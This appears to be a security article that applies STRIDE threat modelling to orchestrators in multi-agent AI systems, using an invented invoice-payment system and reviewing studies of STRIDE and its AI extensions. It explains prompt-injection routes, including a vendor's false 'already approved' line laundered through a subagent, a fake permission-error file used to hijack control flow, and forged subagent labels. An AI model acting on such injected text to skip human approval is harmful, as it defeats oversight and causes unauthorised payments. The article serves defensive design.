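# Securing the Orchestrator in Multi-Agent AI Systems: STRIDE Threat Modelling of Routing, State and Prompts

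## What an orchestrator does and where an attacker can reach it

An orchestrator is the component of a multi-agent AI system that assigns work to the agents, decides what happens next and combines the results. It may be a language model, ordinary program code or a mix of both. Companies already run such systems to schedule cloud operations, write and execute code and manage financial workflows, according to Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026).

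An attacker who can influence the orchestrator gains some use of every tool and permission the other agents hold. The attacker has three targets: the routing decision, the shared state and the orchestrator prompt. The routing decision is the choice of which agent or step runs next. The shared state is the stored record of the task (plan, results, flags and history). The orchestrator prompt is all the text the orchestrator's model receives at a step. Analysts can use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types from Microsoft, to search a design for weaknesses in all three.

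### Agents, subagents and the harness

A language model on its own only produces text. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use rather than following a fixed script. The agent works in a loop: it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. In Anthropic's example, an agent handling a travel expense claim transcribes the receipts, categorises each expense and submits it. If the company's system rejects a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the expense policy. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or the expense software, and without them the agent could read the receipts but not submit the expenses.

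A subagent is an agent that receives a subtask from the orchestrator and reports back. The harness is the software around the models that starts agents, passes messages and enforces permissions. Anthropic instead uses the word for the instructions and guardrails a model operates under, while Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, uses it for the model, tools, prompts and execution logic together. Permissions matter most for security because a model can only request an action, which the harness then carries out or refuses.

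Systems with one central orchestrator are among the most widely used, according to *InconLens* (2026). The orchestrator breaks the user's request into intermediate goals, assigns subtasks to specialised agents, monitors progress, and then continues, changes strategy or stops. Zhang divides the work into five decisions: when to start a subagent, whom to delegate to, how to communicate, how to combine the results and when to stop. A single task can involve many of these decisions. Zhang cites Moonshot's reports of up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. Nobody can review each of thousands of steps, so most of the orchestrator's choices stand unless code or another model checks them.

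### An invented invoice system

Suppose a company receives invoices by email and processes them with a language model that orchestrates three subagents. The document reader opens each attachment and extracts the details. The ledger agent compares them with the company's purchase orders. The payment agent can send money.

For each invoice, the shared state holds the vendor, the amount and an "approved" flag, which starts as false. A person must approve any payment above $5,000. For smaller amounts the orchestrator sets the flag itself once the ledger agent reports a match. A coded rule then sends every invoice with a true flag to the payment agent.

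### One orchestration step

Suppose a printing firm has sent an invoice for $3,200. The system handles it by repeating one step several times:

1. The harness assembles the orchestrator prompt from the standing instructions, the user's request, the current state and any reports from subagents. In LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems, developers can keep the whole conversation history as a list of messages inside the state, as LangChain's *Graph API overview* explains. At the start, the prompt for the printing invoice contains the payment policy, the request to process the day's invoices and a nearly empty record.
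2. The orchestrator chooses an agent. In Anthropic's software kit for building agents, the model compares the task with a short description of each subagent in ordinary language, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. A subagent normally starts with a fresh conversation, and the orchestrator's written instruction is the only content that passes to it from the orchestrator's side. Here the document reader receives the location of the attachment and a request for the vendor and amount.
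3. The subagent works and reports. In Anthropic's kit only its final message returns, and its intermediate tool calls and results stay behind. This keeps the orchestrator prompt short. It also means that the orchestrator never sees the invoice, only the document reader's account of it.
4. The harness updates the state. LangGraph stores state in named slots, and by default a new value overwrites the old one, though a developer can make a slot append instead. Any step in the graph can write to any slot, including slots outside the input it declares. Unless the developer adds a check, then, the code that runs the document reader could write to "approved" as easily as to "amount".
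5. The orchestrator continues or stops. The printing invoice still needs a ledger check, so the harness assembles a new prompt and the cycle begins again.

### Routing by model, by rule and in fixed order

When a model does the routing, as in the choice between the document reader and the ledger agent, any text in its prompt can affect the outcome. This helps the model adapt when a task changes unexpectedly, but an attacker may also be able to change the routing just by getting text into the prompt.

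In LangGraph, a developer can code the routing by attaching a function to a step. The function receives the current state and returns the name of the next step. The invoice system's payment rule works this way. Persuasive text has no effect on a rule that only tests whether a flag is true, so an attacker has to get the flag changed. However, a LangGraph routing function can also call a language model, and then it has the weaknesses of model routing even though it looks like coded routing.

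In a fixed-order system, the developer sets the sequence of agents in advance, so nothing an attacker writes can change which agent runs next. But the agents still pass along what they have read, and one of them may act on it. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested a fixed-order system alongside centrally orchestrated ones and found it vulnerable too.

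Many designs combine these methods, and developers need to be careful where they connect. LangChain warns developers not to give the same step both a fixed connection and a dynamic one, because both paths can then run. If a fixed connection from the ledger agent to the payment agent were left in the invoice system, the payment agent would pay invoices regardless of the flag's value, even without an attacker.

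Control can also move between agents. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a manager pattern, in which one agent calls specialists as tools and keeps ownership of the reply, and a handoff pattern, in which a specialist takes over a branch of the work. After a handoff, an attacker would most want to reach the specialist's prompt. The invoice orchestrator uses the manager pattern, so it keeps control throughout.

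### Content and status reports

Subagents send back two kinds of information, which Triedman and colleagues call data and metadata. Data is the content an agent produces, such as "Printing firm, $3,200". Metadata is operational information, such as status reports, error messages and progress updates. A status report like "The attachment would not open" matters more for routing, since the orchestrator will probably respond by trying another agent or method.

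This responsiveness makes multi-agent systems good at recovering from real errors, and Triedman and colleagues exploited it in their attack. They created a file whose text imitated a permission error and claimed that the file had to be run as a program before it could be read. The file-reading agent reported this as its result, and the orchestrator responded as it would to a genuine error. Such attacks are a form of control-flow hijacking because they change which agents or tools run, and in what order.

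A harness can keep some status information separate from what subagents write. In Anthropic's kit, a service error that cuts a subagent short never arrives as that subagent's result. The harness also scans each final message for imitations of tags that only the harness should produce, disables them by inserting a backslash, and adds a warning line. It leaves all other text unchanged, so a plain English sentence falsely stating that the ledger check had passed would still reach the orchestrator.

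Developers can misread even genuine status values. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, a "completed" label on the action of creating or waiting for a subagent does not mean that the subagent has finished its task. A developer who assumed it did would write a coded rule that sends work onward too early.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. For example, an employee might tell the invoice orchestrator to disregard the $5,000 limit. In indirect injection, the text arrives in content that the system reads, such as the invoice itself, and the user is usually the victim. According to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a direct attack requires the ability to query the model, while an indirect attack requires control over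 a resource that the model will take in.

The weakness behind both is hard to remove. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the user's text as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because a model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, and advises them to limit what a system can do once an attack succeeds.

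David C prefers to describe the problem as a confused deputy, a computer security term for a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The payment agent is an obvious candidate, since it can send money and the vendor cannot. The document reader can also be a confused deputy, even though it has no power over payments, because the orchestrator trusts its reports. Triedman and colleagues describe how subagents in this position launder an attacker's request, so that it reaches the orchestrator looking like the output of a trusted agent.

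Such attacks cross a trust boundary, a point where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The invoice system has an obvious one between the vendor's attachment and the document reader. The boundary between the document reader and the orchestrator is easier to miss because both belong to the company, but the reader's report consists largely of text the vendor wrote. Nguyen and colleagues list a related threat, in which one agent builds the inputs for an action from untrusted data and a second agent carries out the action, treating the inputs as if the first had already checked them. They compiled their catalogue of 193 threats by prompting a generative model to look for weaknesses and having a specialist review the output, so the threats listed are plausible but may never have been carried out.

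### Three positions for an attacker

The weakest attacker, such as anyone who can email the company an invoice, controls only content that the system reads. Triedman and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who cannot address the system directly but can prepare a webpage, an email attachment, an image or an audio file for it to find. They also assume that every agent is benign.

A stronger attacker controls a subagent or the identity it displays. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can alter one subagent's context or its label. The label shows which model the subagent runs on, whether that model is top-tier or cheaper, and whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The attacker cannot change the harness, permissions or tools, and so can do harm only through the orchestrator's decisions. A forged label can influence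 those decisions because the orchestrator consults labels when it chooses which subagent to trust with a job, and that choice can also determine the subagent's permissions. If the company rented its ledger agent from an outside supplier, a dishonest supplier could report matches that do not exist.

The third attacker can write to storage, perhaps through a stolen database password or a flaw in the software that saves the state, and doesn't need to deceive a model. LangGraph can save the state between steps, and a run that resumes after a pause uses the saved copy. If the attacker changed "approved" to true while a $9,000 invoice was waiting for a manager's answer, the payment rule would treat the invoice as approved once the run resumed.

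These positions overlap in some designs. In OpenAI's service, the main agent and its subagents share one filesystem, and subagents inherit the configured external tools and their credentials. If the shared state is stored in that filesystem, an attacker who takes over a subagent can probably write to it. An attacker who controls only a document may get equally far if the document causes a subagent to use its tools.

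### How the three targets connect

The orchestration step can be written as four assignments, where *t* counts the steps:

```
prompt(t)   = assemble(instructions, request, state(t))
route(t)    = model(prompt(t))   or   rule(state(t))
report(t)   = work of the agent that route(t) selects
state(t+1)  = update(state(t), report(t))
```

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) models agent systems in a similar way, as rounds in which the agents' actions draw responses and the system then forms a new state. Whatever enters the state at one step can therefore return in the prompt at the next. The prompt determines the model's routing, and the routing determines which agent writes to the state next.

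A vendor who wants a $9,000 invoice paid without review could add a line to the document saying that the finance department has already approved it. The document reader includes the line in its report, and the harness saves the report in the history. At the next step, the line appears in the orchestrator prompt as part of a report from the company's own agent. If the model treats the line as a genuine status report, it skips the request for human approval and sets the flag. Because the flag is true, the coded rule sends the invoice to the payment agent. The vendor has affected the prompt, the state and the routing by changing only the document.

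Experiments would be needed to show whether a particular model would treat the line as true. If it did, nothing later in this design would catch the mistake. The flag holds only true or false, with no provenance (a record of where the value came from), so the payment rule applies the same way whether the value came from a manager's approval or a sentence the vendor wrote.

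## How STRIDE works, how well analysts do with it, and how it has been extended for AI agents

Engineers use STRIDE to find security threats in a system's design, ideally before anyone has built it. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced it to Microsoft's product teams in *The threats to our products*. They define a threat as any potential event that could harm the system's resources, a vulnerability as the flaw that makes the event possible, and an attack as an action that exploits the flaw. A STRIDE analysis produces a list of threats, but someone still has to examine the finished software for the vulnerabilities that would make each one possible.

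### The six categories

The name combines the initials of the six categories. Kohnfelder and Garg called the third one "repudiability", which later became "repudiation". In 2007 Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, published a chart that pairs each category with the security property it violates:

| Category | Property violated | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
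| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonates a person, machine or program | Copies a login page to collect passwords |
| Tampering | Integrity | Changes data or code | Alters a packet as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denies an action that nobody can prove | Denies sending an unsigned message |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposes information to people with no right to see it | Publishes a customer list |
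| Denial of service | Availability | Makes a service slow or unusable | Crashes a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gains abilities that nobody granted | Turns an ordinary account into an administrator's |

Some of the 1999 descriptions are broader than these one-line versions. Kohnfelder and Garg count it as tampering when an attacker causes a trusted party to change data improperly. That covers a confused deputy, such as a document reader that writes a vendor's false claim into the shared state. Their elevation of privilege category includes running untrusted data as code inside a trusted process. Prompt injection is similar because it also turns data into instructions. The original categories can therefore cover attacks on language models, even though Kohnfelder and Garg wrote them with Windows in mind.

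### From a diagram to a list of threats

Microsoft's teams at first found threats by brainstorming. Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008), writes that this may work for experts, but that even their results can be incomplete and hard to repeat. Telling other engineers to "think like an attacker" meant little to many of them. He suggests that security experts try thinking like a professional chef to see why. Microsoft moved to a more structured method, STRIDE per element, which engineers with modest security knowledge can follow. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (2015), describe much the same procedure. Together the two accounts give five steps:

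1. **Draw the data-flow diagram.** It has four kinds of element. External parties are people and systems outside the team's control, processes are running code, data stores hold data at rest, and data flows carry information between the others. A dotted line marks each trust boundary. Shostack says a typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements.
2. **State the assumptions.** The team might assume that an attacker can eavesdrop on the network, or that users must log in. Assumptions determine which threats apply. One student team in the study by Scandariato and colleagues assumed unlimited storage, which removed some denial-of-service threats from its analysis.
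3. **Apply the categories to each element.** A table gives the categories to consider for each kind of element, and a catalogue of examples helps the analyst turn a category into a specific threat.
4. **Record the threats.** STRIDE has no compulsory format. The students described each threat as a "misuse case", an account of what the attacker does that also notes how the system could prevent or detect it.
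5. **Choose mitigations.** Microsoft's order of preference was to redesign the feature, use a standard protection such as an access-control list, invent a new protection (with caution), or accept the risk. The team then checks that the diagram still matches the code and that every threat has a response.

The table in the third step looks like this:

| Element | S | T | R | I | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
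| External party | yes | | yes | | | |
| Data flow | | yes | | yes | yes | |
| Data store | | yes | logs only | yes | yes | |
| Process | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Repudiation applies to a data store when the store is a log, because an attacker can delete the entries that would show what happened. An orchestrator's shared state often contains the history of the task, so it needs to be checked for repudiation too.

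The table came from an unpublished study in which Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard examined vulnerabilities in public and Microsoft records. It concentrates on the kinds of problem for which Microsoft issues updates. Shostack does not claim that it applies everywhere, and he expects other organisations to extend or replace it. An empty cell means only that Microsoft did not usually see that threat against that kind of element.

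The row for external parties needs care in systems where people approve what agents do. An analyst who follows it strictly will ask whether someone could impersonate the approver, and whether the approver could later deny having approved. Nguyen and colleagues describe a different problem, approval fatigue, in which reviewers who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. A workflow with five agents can turn one operation into five approval requests, and an attacker can time a dangerous request to arrive when many others are waiting. This involves neither impersonation nor denial, so the row doesn't prompt an analyst to consider it, though a careful analyst might still find it by examining the flow of requests to the reviewer. Shostack lists modelling people as an open problem.

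The amount of work grows quickly with the diagram. For *E* external parties, *F* flows, *S* stores and *P* processes, the number of element and category pairs, leaving aside the extra check for logs, is

```
pairs = 2E + 3(F + S) + 6P
```

In the first two years of the study by Scandariato and colleagues, the average diagram had 2.3 external parties, 8.9 flows, 1.1 stores and 2 processes, which gives about 47 pairs. Each pair can produce several specific threats, and the researchers counted 214 possible threats for the average diagram. Analysts shorten the list by reduction. If several flows are open to the same kind of eavesdropping, for example, they describe the threat once.

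### What students find and miss

Microsoft had used STRIDE for years without publishing figures on how well it worked, and Scandariato and colleagues set out to measure this by observing 57 final-year master's students in computer science. Teams, mostly of four, analysed the design of a digital publishing system for newspapers. The students had three lectures and a four-hour laboratory session, then about ten days to finish the work at home. In the first two years of the study, 41 students analysed a version with no security controls. In the third, 16 students analysed a version with controls on login and access.

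In the first two years, the average team reported 21 valid threats and 5 wrong ones, and missed 39. Teams found 1.8 valid threats per hour of searching, or 0.9 counting the time spent writing them up. The rate fell to 0.5 in the third year, when the diagrams were more than three times as large. Across all three years, 19% to 24% of the reported threats were wrong, and the teams missed 64% to 69% of the threats they could have found.

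Teams varied widely around these averages. One team found 53 valid threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Spending more time did not reliably help. Students understood repudiation least, and reported about as many wrong threats as valid ones in that category. They missed the most threats in denial of service. They found the method fairly easy and didn't seem to realise how much they had overlooked, so a team that finds STRIDE easy may stop too early.

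To get the figure for missed threats, the researchers counted the applicable entries in STRIDE's own catalogue of examples that each team had failed to use. They also accepted a threat as valid only if it clearly matched an entry. A student who thought of a real attack outside the catalogue would have received no credit, and an attack of that kind that the whole class overlooked would not have counted as missed. The study therefore measures how completely students worked through Microsoft's list, but it can't show how much of real attackers' activity the list covers, which matters more for a new kind of system such as an AI orchestrator.

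Later experiments compared two ways of going through the diagram. STRIDE per element examines each component alone. STRIDE per interaction examines components in connected pairs, such as a sensor sending readings to a gateway, and has a longer table of what to check. In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) randomly assigned 110 master's students, in 27 teams, to use one of the methods to analyse a home-monitoring system in a four-hour session. The per-element teams found 62% of the threats present, against 49% for the per-interaction teams. This difference was statistically significant, but the differences in speed and accuracy were not.

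In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students in 22 teams, who had about two hours. The per-interaction teams did slightly better this time, but the difference was again not statistically significant. They also tested whether the two methods were close enough to treat as equal, but could not establish that. They did not count missed threats, so the replication is not evidence for or against the original experiment's main finding.

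| Study and method | Teams | Valid threats per hour | Reported threats that were valid | Existing threats found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years 1 and 2 | 10 | 1.8 | 81% | 36% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 76% | 31% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per element | 14 | 4.35 | 60% | 62% |
| Tuma and Scandariato, per interaction | 13 | 3.27 | 60% | 49% |
| Mbaka and Tuma, per element | 12 | 2.5 | 40% | not measured |
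| Mbaka and Tuma, per interaction | 10 | 3.57 | 43% | not measured |

Comparing rows within a study is safer than comparing them between studies, because the systems, team sizes and marking rules differed. For example, Mbaka and Tuma marked a threat as wrong if the team left out its description or assumption, and one team had 63 threats marked wrong, largely for this reason.

Studies of students are still relevant to professional practice, because students are a reasonable stand-in for engineers who are new to the method. Shostack estimates that most of Microsoft's practitioners had at most two hours of recent training in threat modelling, less than the students in the first study received. Experiments with students can also compare two versions of the method fairly, since both groups are equally inexperienced. The absolute numbers are a poorer guide to how well an expert, or an engineer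 who had worked on the system for years, would do. The students also analysed conventional software, so the results do not show how well people identify threats to a language model.

### Ranking the risks first

A long list of threats is of limited use if most of them are minor. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) tested a "risk-first" variant called eSTRIDE in two automotive companies. A team using ordinary STRIDE finds threats and then ranks them, whereas a team using eSTRIDE first decides which assets matter most and which security properties each one needs. A software update for a truck, for instance, mainly needs integrity. The team then follows each important asset from its source to its destination and skips the threat categories that don't affect it.

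Each company supplied a system and two teams of three or four people, with one team using each method. The first company makes trucks and buses and routinely performs threat analysis. Its teams studied a phone app that updates the control units in a truck. The second company develops and tests autonomous driving, and its teams had little security experience. They studied a rig for testing driving components.

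The two methods produced valid threats at similar rates. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team found 13 and the STRIDE team 12. At the other company, the eSTRIDE team found 32 and the STRIDE team 40. But the eSTRIDE teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats, with 8 against 4 at the truck maker and 15 against 6 at the other company. The 8 at the truck maker included all 4 that the STRIDE team found.

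The results are promising, but the study was very small. Each company had only one team per method, so the results could reflect differences between the teams rather than the methods. The researchers had also devised eSTRIDE themselves, and they judged which threats were valid and how serious they were, although they consulted the companies' experts on doubtful cases.

The marking rules also had a large effect on measured accuracy. The STRIDE team at the truck maker reported 15 threats with too little detail to assess. One amounted to little more than a claim that someone could hack the phone. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) excluded these 15 threats in an earlier version of *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, which gave the team an accuracy of 100%. The 2021 version counted them as wrong, which lowered the accuracy to 44%. This choice does not affect the finding about high-priority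 threats, which concerns only valid threats.

### Attacks that run through several components

A common objection to STRIDE per element is that each component can look acceptable on its own while the system is unsafe. In the invoice system, for example, the payment rule would work as designed but pay an invoice that nobody had approved, because of a document several steps earlier. Tuma and Scandariato report that automotive practitioners want to analyse whole scenarios for this reason. Analysing connected pairs of components only partly solves the problem, because an attack may involve four or five components.

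Kohnfelder and Garg describe sophisticated attacks in which one minor break-in leads to another until the attacker has done serious damage. Their entries for the six categories also show how one threat can enable the next. Spoofing can hide who performed an action. Tampering with a security log can make it impossible to trace the attacker. Elevation of privilege can expose private data, and can make denial of service worse by giving the attacker a larger share of the system's resources. The division into separate elements came later. An analyst can therefore use the categories to describe a chain of events, but the 1999 article gives no procedure for building one.

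Attack trees offer a procedure. The analyst starts with something the attacker wants, then works backwards through the ways of achieving it. Here is a simple tree for a payroll system:

```
GOAL: change a salary without being traced
  Both of these must happen:
  1. Change the salary record, by either
       a. logging in with a stolen password     (spoofing)
       b. gaining administrator rights          (elevation of privilege)
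  2. Leave no usable evidence, by either
       a. editing the security log              (tampering)
       b. acting where nothing is logged        (repudiation)
```

The attacker needs both numbered steps to reach this goal, so the company can prevent it by making either one impossible. The attacker can choose how to carry out each step, so to block a step the company has to block every option. Protecting the administrator accounts achieves little if stolen passwords still work. Kohnfelder and Garg similarly write that a system is typically no more secure than its weakest link.

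A STRIDE analysis can supply the individual threats at the ends of the branches, while the tree connects them across components. Someone still has to think of the right goals. Evidence for attack trees is also limited. Scandariato and colleagues cite an experiment by Opdahl and Sindre in which 63 students compared attack trees with misuse cases. The trees may have led students to identify more threats, but the experimenters did not check whether those threats were correct and did not test STRIDE.

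The eSTRIDE results are more directly relevant, because teams using that method followed assets through the whole system and found more of the serious threats. They also pruned the list of categories to set priorities, so the study does not show how much each practice helped. The objection is a good reason to go beyond a per-element list but a weaker reason to abandon STRIDE, since an analyst can add trees for the few most harmful outcomes, such as an unauthorised payment.

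### ASTRIDE, STRIDE-AI and MAESTRO

Prompt injection fits under tampering or elevation of privilege, but an engineer who has never heard of it is unlikely to think of it just from reading those category names. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such threats harder to overlook.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, unsafe tool use, poisoning of an agent's memory or context, and subversion of its reasoning. The paper also automates the analysis. Several models that can read images identify possible threats from a diagram of the system, and another language model combines their results into a single list with recommended mitigations.

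The new category, A, is a useful reminder, but it groups attacks by the kind of system they affect, while each of the original six corresponds to a property that an attacker violates. Planting a false instruction in an agent's memory is both tampering and an agent-specific attack, so two analysts could put the same threat in different categories. Analysts already disagree about the original six. In the 2019 report on the truck maker, Tuma and colleagues describe teams debating where spoofing ends and tampering or repudiation begins.

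The evidence for ASTRIDE's automation is weak. Bandara and colleagues trained and tested the models on about 1,200 machine-generated records. They report how the training error fell, and show sample outputs from before and after training. In one sample, a model found only prompt injection before training, but also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use afterwards. They describe the system as accurate, but don't report how many threats it found correctly, how many it missed or how it compared with human analysts. They also acknowledge signs of overfitting, which means the models may have learned the training examples too closely and may do worse on new diagrams.

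Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*, keep six categories but give each a meaning specific to AI. (Mauri and Damiani used the same name for a separate method in 2021.) The new meanings are:

| STRIDE category | Meaning in STRIDE-AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Model impersonation | A service claims to offer a well-known model and records what users type |
| Tampering | Data or model poisoning | An attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data |
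| Repudiation | Loss of provenance | Nobody can trace a harmful output because logging is off |
| Information disclosure | Model inversion | Repeated queries reconstruct a patient's data |
| Denial of service | Resource exhaustion | Inputs make the model use as much computing power as possible |
| Elevation of privilege | Alignment bypass | A prompt persuades the model to ignore its safety training |

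Their procedure also includes attack trees and a risk score, which is likelihood times impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical.

The STRIDE-AI meanings suit a single model better than an orchestrator. An attacker who changes an approval flag in the shared state has tampered with the system without poisoning its training data or its model. An agent that persuades the orchestrator to use another agent's payment tool has gained a privilege, even if no model has produced forbidden content. Analysts could miss both attacks if they replaced the original STRIDE definitions with the new ones, so it would be safer to keep the original definitions and use the STRIDE-AI meanings as additional examples.

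Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their method, STRIDE-AI, on one chatbot, which answered questions about a fictional company and read emails from its customers. They wrote 50 hostile prompts and ran each three times. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time. After the researchers removed markup from retrieved documents and put the emails inside clear delimiters, the rate fell to 15%. This suggests that the two protections helped against those prompts, but it provides little evidence of how well STRIDE-AI finds threats, because prompt injection was already widely known and the researchers did not have a second team look for threats with ordinary STRIDE. They acknowledge that a single test case limits what they can conclude, and that their risk scores depend on the analyst's judgement.

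MAESTRO takes a different approach and divides an agent system into seven layers. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, who credit the framework to Huang and colleagues, describe them as follows:

1. Foundation models, which do the basic reasoning.
2. Data operations, which include the storage and preparation of data.
3. Agent frameworks, which handle orchestration and decisions between agents.
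4. Deployment and infrastructure.
5. Evaluation and observability, which include monitoring.
6. Security and compliance.
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents deal with people and other systems.

An analyst considers threats within each layer and threats that cross between layers. This could help a team notice parts of the system missing from its diagram, such as monitoring tools. The orchestrator falls mainly in the third layer, but its shared state also depends on the second and fourth.

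Zambare and colleagues applied MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent they had built and attacked the agent in two ways. They replayed network traffic to overload it, and they altered the historical log that served as its memory. Both attacks worked, delaying the agent's updates and increasing its computing load. The researchers argue that STRIDE is inadequate for agents because it treats a system as static and can't represent an agent's reasoning. But STRIDE per element would prompt an analyst to consider both attacks, since one is denial of service and the other is tampering with a data store. Their threat table uses labels such as "memory", "planning" and "action" instead of MAESTRO's seven layers, so a reader cannot easily see which layer led to which threat. The experiment shows that the agent was vulnerable, but it provides no evidence that analysts find more threats with MAESTRO than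 with STRIDE.

### OWASP's lists and the comparison of 16 frameworks

Analysts can also start from a list of known problems. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, lists the ten main risks for applications that use language models, including prompt injection. Its Agentic Security Initiative produces guidance on agents. Such lists are useful in the third step of STRIDE, where the analyst needs concrete examples for each category, but less useful as a complete method. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz note that the list for language models identifies vulnerabilities but gives no process for assessing a system, and Zambare and colleagues object that OWASP's guidance does not model how an agent reasons and plans.

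Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security frameworks for AI, including the one from OWASP's agentic initiative, against their machine-drafted catalogue of 193 threats. They had distilled these threats from about 1,700 candidates and sorted them into nine categories, including injection, memory poisoning, data leakage and the exploitation of trust between agents. They scored each framework against each threat on a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2.

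OWASP's agentic initiative came first, with 65.3% coverage. Across all the frameworks, non-determinism (a model's tendency to behave differently on different runs) and data leakage received the least attention, with average scores of 1.231 and 1.340 respectively.

Nguyen and colleagues also state that no framework covers a majority of any single category. This seems impossible at first, because a framework that covered less than half of every category could not cover 65.3% of the whole.

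The two claims probably use different measures. An expected minimum of 2 makes sense if the scores are 1, 2 and 3, since on a scale from 0 to 2 it would demand full marks. On a scale from 1 to 3, 65.3% of the maximum score is an average of about 1.96, just below the expected minimum. But a framework that covered nothing at all would still score 1 on every item, which is 33.3% of the maximum. If the scale is adjusted so that no coverage counts as zero, the result is

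```
(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.48
```

or about 48%. That removes the contradiction for the total, though the scores for each category would be needed to confirm the claim about categories. If this reading is right, the leading framework did rather worse than "65.3% coverage" suggests, and no one should take the figure to mean that it addresses two-thirds of the threats.

The way the researchers built the catalogue also lowers the scores. They told the generative model to explain how each threat differs from those already documented for single AI systems, and to avoid repeating what several NIST publications cover. This was reasonable for a study of multi-agent systems, but a framework gets no credit for the ordinary threats it handles well. The comparison is therefore better for finding neglected subjects than for judging how much protection a framework gives.

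Nguyen and colleagues do not list STRIDE among the frameworks in their abstract and introduction, and their headline results include no score for it. A score would be hard to interpret anyway, because STRIDE is a procedure whose coverage depends on who uses it. Many items in the catalogue do fit STRIDE's categories. In one, an agent makes its tool calls appear in the log under another agent's name, which combines spoofing with repudiation. In another, an attacker sends false reports of failure so that the agents keep making new plans, which is a denial of service. An analyst who applied STRIDE to the log and to the flow of status reports would have reason to consider both threats, but it would take an experiment to show whether most analysts would find them.

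## A STRIDE threat model of an orchestrator, worked through

The invoice system described earlier is small enough to analyse in full. The analysis starts from a data-flow diagram, checks its parts against the six STRIDE categories and proposes a control for each main threat. It also follows one attack from start to finish, in which the contents of an invoice cause the system to pay it without anyone's approval.

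### The diagram and its 76 cells

The diagram has 22 elements. Pairing each element with the categories that apply to its kind gives the number of cells to check:

| Kind | Elements | Categories for each | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| External parties | User, invoice sender | 2 | 4 |
| Processes | Orchestrator, document reader, ledger agent, payment agent | 6 | 24 |
| Data stores | Shared state, prompt store, log | 3 | 9 |
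| Data flows | 13, listed below | 3 | 39 |
| Total | 22 | | 76 |

The user is a member of the finance staff who starts the day's work and answers requests for approval. The orchestrator process includes its language model and the harness code that assembles prompts, merges reports into the state and applies the payment rule. The prompt store holds the standing instructions. The flows are:

- the invoice, from the sender to the document reader (1 flow)
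- requests and approvals from the user to the orchestrator, and questions and results in the other direction (2)
- a subtask from the orchestrator to each subagent, and a report back from each (6)
- the orchestrator's reads from and writes to the shared state (2)
- its reads from the prompt store and its writes to the log (2)

The count depends slightly on which version of Microsoft's table the analyst uses. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and other Microsoft security engineers, lists three categories for every data store. Shostack's 2014 version, reproduced in teaching material from Rose-Hulman, adds a question mark for repudiation. Checking the log and the shared state for repudiation as well brings the total to 78.

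Hernan and colleagues also advise analysts to check that every store has a reader and a writer. This diagram fails that test because nobody writes to the prompt store or reads the log. In a real company, an administrator would edit the standing instructions through a screen or file, and an attacker who gained access to it could rewrite the payment policy. The diagram also leaves out the purchase-order database and the bank. A team would need to add all of these before relying on the results.

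### Where to draw the trust boundaries

The boundaries between the invoice sender and the document reader, and between the user and the orchestrator, are easy to place. A third boundary separates the stores from the processes if other staff or programs can log in to the same database. It is harder to decide whether to draw one between the orchestrator and its subagents.

*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) draws eight boundaries in a healthcare system whose orchestrator plans tasks, calls outside services and prepares prompts for a medical language model. It treats flows that cross a boundary as possible attack paths and assumes that flows inside one are secure. If an analyst drew a single boundary around all the company's invoice software and made the same assumption, the analysis would leave out the document reader's report, which contains the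 vendor's text.

Hernan and colleagues discuss a similar flow between two trusted parts of a sales system. They recommend checking it, but with less effort than a flow from the internet. A strict theorist would ignore it, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They base the level of effort on how exposed the flow is. In a system of language models, a message can be exposed through its content even if no outsider can reach the connection that carries it.

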